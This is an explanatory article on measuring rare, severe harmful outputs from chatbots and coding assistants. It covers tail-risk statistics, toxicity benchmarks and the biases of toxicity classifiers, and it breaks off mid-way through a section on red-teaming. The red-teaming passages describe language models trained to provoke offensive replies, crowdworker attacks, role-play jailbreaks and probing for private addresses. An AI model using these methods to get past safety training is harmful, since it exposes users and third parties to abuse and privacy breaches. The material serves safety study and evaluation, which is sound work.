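# Rare but severe harmful outputs from coding assistants and chatbots

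## Why rare failures matter at scale

Coding assistants and chatbots run on large language models, which write text or computer code in reply to a user's request. Most replies are harmless, but a few cause severe harm. A chatbot may give out dangerous instructions or someone's private data, and a coding assistant may open a security hole or delete files that have no backup. Researchers study how often such replies occur, how much damage follows and how developers can limit it. Much of their vocabulary comes from finance and reliability engineering, where people have long planned for losses they have seldom or never seen. The central term is tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from the rare, worst outcomes and is not visible in an average.

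Rare failures matter because chatbots and coding assistants handle so many requests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A year earlier, ChatGPT's users were already sending about 18 billion messages a week. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests usually contain only hundreds or thousands of queries, so a behaviour can be absent from every test and still occur daily in use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explains that freshly trained models often produce undesirable text, which developers then make improbable through further training and filters. After this safety training, bad replies are still possible but too rare to observe in testing.

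### Two layers of chance

A language model writes a reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each output sampled this way is called a generation, and the same query can produce a different one each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, and higher settings make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models the same harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more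 than one verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) across those combinations.

Harm therefore depends on both the query and the reply the model happens to generate. Most safety tests focus on the queries, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), with testers collecting or searching for dangerous prompts and sampling only one or a few replies to each. Researchers call the chance that one sampled reply to a fixed query shows a given harmful behaviour the elicitation probability. A model's overall failure rate is the average of this probability over the queries that users actually send. The probability can vary greatly between queries that mean the same thing. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated an elicitation probability of about one in a million for Microsoft's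 model Phi-4, compared with 0.19 for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

All of these numbers depend on a judge, the classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge gives a higher failure rate for the same model. Judges also differ from each other, and the two that Larsen compared disagreed on 11% of replies. Judge errors matter more when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in a million and a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, it raises about a thousand false alarms for every real failure.

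### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose that a model fails once in a million replies and answers a million queries a day. The expected number of failures is then 1 a day. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because the chance that all million replies are harmless is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. Some days will have no failures and others will have two or three. Over a week, the chance of at least one rises to 99.9%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures but treat the expected number of failures as the chance of a failure, which is accurate only when the expected number is far below 1.

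By July 2025, ChatGPT was handling about 2.6 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,600 times a day, and one that occurs once in a billion would still happen two or three times a day.

Jones and colleagues define two measures that distinguish how risk is spread across queries from its total. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query in a test or deployment. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one reply in a deployment shows the behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one reply, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The table gives both measures for three invented deployments of a million queries, all with the same expected number of failures.

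| How the risk is spread | Expected failures | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query fails with probability one in a million | 1 | 0.000001 | 63% |
| 1,000 queries fail with probability one in a thousand, the rest never | 1 | 0.001 | 63% |
| One query always fails, the rest never | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The average failure rate is the same in all three rows, but the fixes would differ. A developer who finds the one query that always fails can remove the whole risk by blocking it. When every query has the same tiny chance of failing, blocking particular queries doesn't solve the problem, so the developer has to change the model or check its outputs.

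The 63% figure assumes that replies fail independently, but the expected count does not. If failures came in batches of a hundred, say because many users pasted the same faulty instructions on the same day, the expected number would still be 1 a day, but about 99 days in 100 would have no failures and the other would have a hundred or more. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats replies as independent for convenience but warns that shared features of the service can link them, which would make the usual margins of error too narrow.

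### What a clean test establishes

A developer who runs m tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/m, but can't rule out any rate below that. If the true rate is p, the chance of m clean results in a row is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who had performed 300 operations without complications could still have a true complication rate of 1%.

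AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so under the rule a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. A developer would need three million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. A test of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a thousand replies.

Kaur, more moderate than many critics of safety benchmarks, concludes that a clean result is good evidence against common harms but does little to distinguish between low failure rates. Passing 299 prompts in a row is enough to exclude a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. But a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in a test the size of AdvBench, and a model that fails half as often has a 77% chance.

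The rule also applies only to the kind of trial the developer ran. Sampling three thousand replies to a single prompt bounds only that prompt's elicitation probability. If the developer instead samples one reply to each of three thousand prompts, the bound applies to the average rate for prompts of that sort, and some of them may still have high elicitation probabilities. Distribution shift, a difference between the queries a model was tested on and those it receives in use, can make the true rate much higher than the bound. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial release can reduce this difference, but not when people's use of the model changes over time.

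### Why averages mislead

The discussion so far has treated all failures as equally harmful. When some do more harm than others, two assistants with the same average harm per reply can carry very different risks. For example, assistant A might cause 0.01 units of harm on every reply, while assistant B causes 10 units on one reply in a thousand and none on the rest. Both average 0.01 units per reply.

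Finance has two standard measures for telling such cases apart. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss exceeded only in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within that share. The worst 1% of 1,000 replies from B is ten replies. One of them loses 10 and the other nine lose nothing, so B's CVaR is 10/10, or 1.0. A's CVaR is 0.01, because each of its replies loses 0.01.

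| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VaR, worst 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

VaR ranks A and B in the wrong order. B's loss exceeds zero in only 0.1% of replies, so its VaR for the worst 1% is zero and it looks safer than A. VaR is the loss at which the tail begins, so it ignores how large losses get beyond that point. CVaR accounts for those losses, but someone has to choose what share of replies to count as the tail, and B's CVaR ranges from 0.2 to 10 depending on that choice.

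A small test makes the error worse. A sample of 520 replies from B has a 59% chance of containing no loss. A tester comparing averages would then see 0.01 for A and 0 for B, and would pick B, the assistant with the catastrophic failure. CVaR doesn't prevent this, because the tester can't include a large loss that never appeared in the sample.

### Three meanings of "rare"

People call a harm rare for reasons that have little in common, and the right test depends on which of them applies.

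Sometimes the harmful output itself is rare. A chatbot might refuse the same request for a poison recipe 99,999 times and answer it once. The 3/m rule applies directly here, so a tester needs either very many samples or a better way to find the harmful outputs.

Insecure code is different, because the output is common and only its severe consequences are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant writes a security flaw into one program in five and that attackers exploit one flawed program in 20,000. Then one program in 100,000 leads to a break-in. A tester would find the flaw within a few dozen programs but could not work out the break-in rate from any amount of sampled code, because that rate depends on who runs the program, whether outsiders can reach it and whether a reviewer catches the mistake. Security specialists list types of software weakness, such as passing a user's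 input to a database without checking it, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). They list vulnerabilities in particular products separately, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Testers can look for CWE weaknesses in code that an assistant has just written, but a CVE entry exists only after somebody has found and reported a flaw in an actual product.

A harm can also look rare overall because it falls on a small group of users, even if it is common within that group. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations with people in a mental health crisis and never otherwise, and one in a thousand conversations is of that kind, its overall failure rate is one in 20,000. A tester who samples conversations at random needs about 60,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only about 60 if they sample only conversations with people in crisis.

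Severe failures can also be concentrated in particular questions rather than particular users, as they were in one set of medical tests. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports results for 34 models on a set of clinical questions, under six conditions that included giving the models evidence or letting them search for it. The dangerous errors clustered in a small subset of questions. All 34 models got the highest-ranked question wrong, and 33 made a high-risk error on it. Several questions had high-risk error rates above 60% even when averaged over all six conditions. On these questions, a second opinion from another model would give false reassurance, and asking the same model again would probably not help much either. A user's risk depends almost entirely on whether they happen to ask one of these questions.

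### Accidents and attacks

An accidental failure happens when a user asks for something ordinary and gets something harmful. A provoked failure happens when somebody tries to make the system misbehave, often with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. The same probability of a harmful reply poses different risks in the two cases. If a query draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts on average, a person who asks it once will almost certainly not see that reply, but an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

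The average failure rate over ordinary traffic is a reasonable guide to accidents, but the worst-query risk matters more for attacks, because attackers choose their queries and can share prompts that work. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that seems useless after thousands of test attempts but works after a million in real use. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that an attacker's attempts are not independent trials, because the attacker changes the prompt in response to what has failed. Developers try to find such inputs first through red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately search for inputs that make a system misbehave. A high success rate in this search shows that a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary users will run into it.

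The two sometimes overlap. A frustrated user who keeps rephrasing a refused question is also searching for a failure, but means no harm.

### What makes a harm severe

The losses of 0.01 and 10 in the example of the two assistants reflect a judgement about severity, which depends in large part on whether anyone can undo the damage. A user can ignore an insulting reply and a programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can retract a home address that strangers have copied or reverse a death. Irreversible harms deserve particular weight because developers usually improve software by releasing it and repairing the faults that appear, which is too late for the first victims.

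The number of people affected also matters, and it can be far larger than the number of harmful outputs. A chatbot's wrong answer about a drug dose usually reaches one reader, while a flaw in code that thousands of other programs use reaches everyone who depends on those programs, although each counts as one harmful output.

The harm also depends on whether anyone notices the failure in time. A reader sees a toxic reply at once and can report it, but an insecure program runs as its author intended until an attacker finds the vulnerability, perhaps years later. By then other programmers may have copied the code. Failures that users deliberately provoke can be the hardest to notice, because the person who receives the dangerous reply wanted it and has no reason to report it.

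## Toxic text from harmless prompts: RealToxicityPrompts

Toxic language was one of the first harms that researchers measured in language models on a large scale. The leading models of 2020 had no safety training and continued whatever text they received, so an autocomplete tool could finish a user's sentence with an insult or a racist remark. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of about 100,000 half-sentences to measure how readily this happened. The benchmark used the worst of many continuations rather than the average one, which makes it an early attempt to measure rare but severe outputs.

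### How the test works

The half-sentences come from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages linked from Reddit. Gehman and colleagues scored its sentences with the Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective rates a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of this scale, cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. They then scored the prompts separately and counted 21,744 as toxic, with scores of at least 0.5, and 77,272 as non-toxic. Each model generated 25 continuations of every prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and the researchers scored these with Perspective too.

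More than a third of the non-toxic prompts are the openings of toxic sentences. Half of the full sentences scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, but only about 22,000 of their first halves did. By comparison, only 2.1% of the documents in the corpus scored as toxic. The researchers deliberately oversampled toxic material because it is rare online, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often an ordinary user would see toxic text.

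Perspective's scores estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore not necessarily more offensive than one that scores 0.5, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. The highest-scoring continuation may not be the one that would do the most harm.

### Two measures of the worst continuation

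Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For each prompt, both metrics depend only on the worst continuation, even if the other 24 are harmless.

Both measures also grow with the number of continuations. In a hypothetical example, each continuation of a prompt has a 3% chance of being toxic, toxic continuations score 0.8, and the rest score 0.1. The chance of at least one toxic continuation among n is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, and the expected maximum score is 0.1 plus 0.7 times that chance.

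| Continuations sampled | Average score | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 95% |

The model is the same in every row. Real models follow the same pattern. When GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, wrote text without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 attempts and 0.65 over 100. Figures from tests that sampled different numbers of continuations are therefore not comparable.

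### Results for five models

Gehman and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and CTRL, a model that can imitate different kinds of sources. They ran CTRL in two styles, linked web pages and Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
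| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

Toxic prompts led to more toxic text, but about half of the non-toxic prompts also led to at least one toxic continuation. Model size made little difference, as GPT-3 was about as toxic as the tested version of GPT-2 despite being more than a thousand times as large. The Wikipedia version of CTRL was much less toxic than the other models when it wrote without a prompt, but nearly as toxic when it continued sentences from the web.

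These failures were not rare. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, GPT-2's 48% would mean that about 2.6% of its individual continuations were toxic. The true average must be higher if prompts differ, because a prompt that produces toxic text 25 times counts only once toward the 48%. Some prompts were much riskier than others, since 1,225 prompts drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more from every model in the table. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were innocuous and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

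The researchers traced the problem to the training data. About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set scored as toxic, and at least 40,000 came from links shared on a quarantined Reddit forum. Welbl and colleagues later trained a model on a cleaner collection, in which 0.6% of documents were toxic. Without a prompt, it had a toxicity probability of 16%, compared with 33% for GPT-2.

### What detoxification achieved

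Gehman and colleagues also tried five ways to make GPT-2 less toxic.

| Method | How it works | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| Attribute label | Trains the model on labelled text, then adds a "non-toxic" label to each prompt | 84% | 44% |
| Word filter | Blocks a list of swear words and slurs | 81% | 43% |
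| Vocabulary shift | Makes tokens associated with non-toxic text more likely | 80% | 39% |
| Further training | Trains the model on about 150,000 non-toxic documents | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | Uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes | 49% | 17% |

The word filter had little effect, which suggests that most of the toxic continuations did not depend on the listed words. PPLM ("plug and play language models") has the lowest figures, but it was so slow that the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. With 25, its 17% figure would have been between 17% and 37%, depending on how unevenly the risk was spread across prompts. That range includes the 23% for further training, so the results don't show which of the two methods worked better.

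A year later, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reduced toxicity much further with simple methods. They removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.05 from the training data and used a second classifier to reject toxic outputs, which lowered toxicity probability to 8% for toxic prompts and 1% for non-toxic ones. The problem was nearly solved by the benchmark's measures, so the researchers asked people to check the results.

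### Classifier errors and their cost

The human raters agreed that detoxified models were less toxic on average. But when they read continuations from the strongly detoxified models that Perspective had scored above 0.75, they judged most of them to be harmless. False alarms often outnumber real failures when failures become rare, so lowering the score further might not make the model any less toxic.

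The mistakes also affected some groups more than others. Among outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Gehman and colleagues had already found that Perspective's scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in African American English, although the correlations were weak (0.16 for prompts and 0.21 for the original second halves). *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) attributes such errors to the labelled comments that classifiers learn from. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat the dialect or the mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity.

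Detoxification passes these errors on to the language model. Xu and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Detoxifying GPT-2 with PPLM multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. In a separate test, crowdworkers found that detoxified models stayed on topic less well when the prompt was in African American English. Speakers of the dialect might have to change how they write to get useful replies.

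This damage did not show up in average perplexity on general web text. Gehman and colleagues had tested several of their detoxified models on such text, and perplexity rose only slightly, from 18.0 to at most 19.0. But African American English makes up very little of such text (0.07% of documents in the collection that Welbl and colleagues used), so a model could become much worse at it without noticeably changing the average.

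Welbl and colleagues argue, however, that the trade-off is "not necessarily unavoidable" if researchers can build less biased classifiers. Their human raters also found that filtering reduced toxicity for prompts in both dialects, from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. Perspective scores still showed a gap between the dialects after filtering. The human ratings did not show that gap, but they covered only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

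### Changing scores and the end of Perspective

Laboratories adopted the benchmark quickly. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model, used the benchmark's prompts and noted that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for applications. A Jigsaw manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to evaluate models or remove harmful training data.

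Jigsaw kept retraining the classifier, however, and did not announce every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the original prompts, and the number rated toxic dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public comparison run by Stanford University. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its text was the same. HELM had also sampled five continuations per prompt rather than 25, so its figures were never comparable with the original RealToxicityPrompts figures.

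Many of the changes were improvements. The old version gave a toxicity score of 0.87 to the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.84 to "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that". The new version gave them 0.01 and 0.11. It also flagged some inventive swearing that the old one had missed. But researchers who copied older scores into new papers were comparing results from two different versions of the classifier.

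Jigsaw will run Perspective until December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new model's continuations or check an old result by scoring it again. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, but this dataset can't be used to score new texts.

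Their review of 241 papers is the most thorough criticism of Perspective. They object that researchers used it both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so a model could reproduce Perspective's errors and still get a good score. They also report that Perspective often misses hateful text with no openly offensive words. For tail risk, this may be a worse fault than flagging harmless text, because fluent propaganda could get a lower toxicity score than a swear word.

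Hartmann and colleagues also give some of the best arguments in Perspective's defence. It detected hate speech better than academic classifiers in realistic tests, although all of them did poorly. Jigsaw itself reported that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, then ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Critics know so much about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw documented them, while the makers of many rival tools have published far less.

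### Tests for current models

No single benchmark has replaced RealToxicityPrompts, but its non-toxic prompts reveal less about chatbots with safety training, which are less likely to continue a harmless half-sentence with abuse. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that open models trained to follow instructions were less toxic than their original versions, and that non-toxic prompts generally led to non-toxic text.

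Researchers who still use the prompts therefore tend to choose harder conditions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests reasoning models on 1,200 toxic prompts, in some cases with explicit instructions to write something toxic and violent. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses models without safety training because they produce toxic text more readily. It counts a prompt as a failure if any of three continuations is toxic, but samples them at a temperature of only 0.1. Such a test is less likely to find rare toxic outputs than the original, which sampled 25 continuations at a temperature of 1.

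Other prompts can still produce high rates of toxic text. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four small instruction-following models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families gave toxic replies to 34% to 40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The researchers chose these prompts as a stress test, so the result shows how the models respond to provocation rather than to ordinary use. Developers also search for offensive replies directly through red-teaming.

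The available replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and has similar biases. OpenAI's free moderation service can change without a new version name, which would recreate the rescoring problem. Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, takes a written definition of harmful content as part of its input, so two researchers using the same model can measure different things.

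### SHARP: ranking models by their worst replies

Some newer tests use language models as judges and cover more than offensive wording. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) ranked 11 models by the CVaR of their scores for social harm. Each model replied once to each of 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of which were also among the 11 ranked, rated every reply for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and factual unreliability.

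Each reply gets four harm scores between 0 and 1. SHARP converts each score h into −ln(1 − h), with a tiny correction to keep the logarithm finite, and adds the four results. A reply that scores 0.5 on one kind of harm and 0 on the others totals 0.69, one that scores 0.5 on all four totals 2.77, and a single score of 0.99 gives 4.6. The formula gives extra weight to scores near the maximum. The CVaR covers the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 replies per model.

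The table shows six of the models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of a model's total score that comes from its worst 5% of replies.

| Model | Average | CVaR, worst 5% | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 23% |
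| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

Ranking all 11 models by CVaR instead of the average changes only the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which swap second and third place. Even this may be chance, because the two models' margins of error overlap on both measures. Abhishek and colleagues present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a decision that CVaR would reverse, but these models are seventh and eighth in both rankings. The paper's tables also don't support the claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail.

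The last column suggests one reason why the rankings agree. For the safest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than half of the total came from one prompt in 20, so its average already depended heavily on its worst replies. The worst replies also made up a larger share of the total for the safer models in the table. A developer trying to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5 would gain most by studying its 45 worst replies, while Llama 3.1 405B had problems across many more prompts.

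The scores don't measure real-world damage, and a refusal can count as a safe reply even when it is useless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the replies and were also among the models tested, although removing any one judge left the ranking mostly unchanged. Each model answered each prompt only once, which is a more serious limit for studying rare failures. SHARP's tail consists of the prompts that went worst on a single attempt, so a prompt that draws a severely harmful reply once in 100 attempts would probably look safe.

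## Red-teaming of chatbots by people and by models

A fixed set of prompts, such as RealToxicityPrompts or the 901 prompts in SHARP, can reveal only the failures that those prompts trigger. Red-teamers write new prompts to look for failures that nobody has seen yet. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games to cybersecurity and then to AI. Few AI researchers knew of it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Two studies from earlier in 2022 had already tried red-teaming on a large scale, one using a language model to write the attacks and the other using paid workers.

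### A language model as the attacker

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Gopher also generated the test questions, and a smaller model estimated the probability that each of the chatbot's answers was offensive. The smaller model had been trained on an earlier set of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

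In the simplest method, the researchers gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue. They collected half a million different questions, and the judge classed 3.7% of the replies (18,444) as offensive. Only 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves, so more than a third of the offensive replies must have followed inoffensive questions, even if every offensive question drew an offensive reply.

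The other methods used these successes to write questions that worked more often.

| Method | How Gopher wrote the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Continued a heading, with no examples | 3.7% of replies offensive |
| Few-shot | Saw five earlier questions, with a strong preference for successful ones | More offensive replies, similar variety |
| Supervised learning | Trained on the questions that had succeeded | About as many offensive replies as few-shot, less variety |
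| Reinforcement learning | Received a higher reward for more offensive replies | Over 40% of replies offensive in one setting |

In the few-shot method, a question whose reply was certainly offensive was about 22,000 times as likely to appear among the examples as one whose reply was certainly harmless. In reinforcement learning, the reward was −ln(1 − r), where r is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. SHARP later used the same formula for its harm scores. A model trained only on this reward tends to repeat one successful question, so the researchers added a penalty for changing the model too much from its starting point. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

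With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as successful as those that people had written for the earlier conversations. No method produced both the most varied and the most successful questions. Variety probably matters more in a search for rare failures, because ten thousand versions of the invisibility question mostly reveal the same weakness.

People and models also found different problems. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the earlier human-led conversations. The human attackers were blunter, and 36% of their questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% for any automated method.

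Perez and colleagues then used Gopher to hold whole conversations with the chatbot, 4,000 for each method and up to eight messages from each side. When Gopher was set up to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The more offensive replies the chatbot had given in a row, the more likely the next one was to be offensive. A test that stops after one question would miss this. The same approach turned up leaked training data and contact details, which the next section covers with other privacy failures.

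### People as attackers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers to attack models from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The workers held 38,961 conversations, most of them one to four turns long, without knowing which model they were talking to. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

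The researchers used the workers' choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. They used this model to grade the attacks and to build two of the four types of chatbot they tested. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Type of chatbot | How it works | Attacks | Change with size, by preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Sees one example conversation | 5,152 | No clear change |
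| Prompted | Sees 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | No clear change |
| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 replies and shows the two with the best scores | 3,981 | No clear change |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Learns to write replies that score well | 7,871 | Harder to attack |

The rejection sampling model was the hardest to attack, although the RLHF model matched its score at the largest size. The researchers thought that the rejection sampling model's replies were often harmless because they were evasive.

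The effect of size on RLHF models is less certain than the table suggests. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of chatbot. RLHF also trains a model to maximise the preference score, so the larger models may have scored better partly because they were better at maximising that score. Even the safer types produced many harmful replies, which lowered their average scores only a little.

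The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which surprised the researchers. In their earlier work, the same kind of prompt had made models less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. They suggest that the benchmark's fixed half-sentences are less adversarial than a person who can change tactics during a conversation.

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. This figure depends heavily on which workers attacked which models. About 50 workers carried out about 80% of all the attacks, and nearly half of all the attacks targeted the largest prompted model. Some workers reused a template that asked for insults about one group after another, because they earned more by finishing more conversations. The main results for model size and training held when the researchers adjusted for very active and unusually skilled workers.

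Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Three people rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale as the original attacker. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the four raters on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Leaving out the original attacker raised it to 0.55. Judging some conversations also required expert knowledge, because a reader who knows no chemistry can't tell whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work.

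### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot on questions written by Gopher. The chatbot's failure rate was 3.7% when Gopher wrote the questions one way and more than 40% when it wrote them another way. Neither figure is the failure rate that ordinary users would have seen, because red-teaming does not measure how often users send each kind of question.

Suppose a certain kind of question draws an offensive reply 40% of the time. It would cause four offensive replies per million user messages if one message in 100,000 were of that kind, and 4,000 if one in 100 were. Red-teamers who found this kind of question would have the same evidence in both cases.

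With half a million questions, the margin of error on the 3.7% is about 0.05 percentage points, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of questions Gopher tends to generate, and generating more of them wouldn't change that. To estimate the rate in actual use, a tester needs a sample of real queries or a good imitation of them.

When red-teamers find no harmful outputs, the result is even harder to interpret, because they may never have tried an attack that would have worked. None of the 38,961 attacks in Anthropic's study asked for harmful code, although the models had learned from some code and might have produced it. The company's own staff also found that an RLHF model would write abuse when they asked it to play a malicious character, a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. If the crowdworkers had found no harmful outputs, that would have shown little about whether the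 models had either weakness.

The 3/m rule can help when testers draw questions at random from a source they can describe. Perez and colleagues had Gopher write 100,000 questions designed to elicit a home address. Only one reply contained text formatted as an address, and it appeared to be made up. With no real addresses in 100,000 replies, the rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/100,000, or 0.003%. A million similar questions could still produce up to about 30 real addresses.

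The researchers concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out real home addresses. This is reasonable for the questions they tried, but the bound does not cover addresses in formats that the automatic search did not recognise, or attackers who ask about a particular person. Later researchers developed forecasts that can help developers decide where to use their computing power for red-teaming, but these also start from a particular set of queries.

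### The charge of "security theater"

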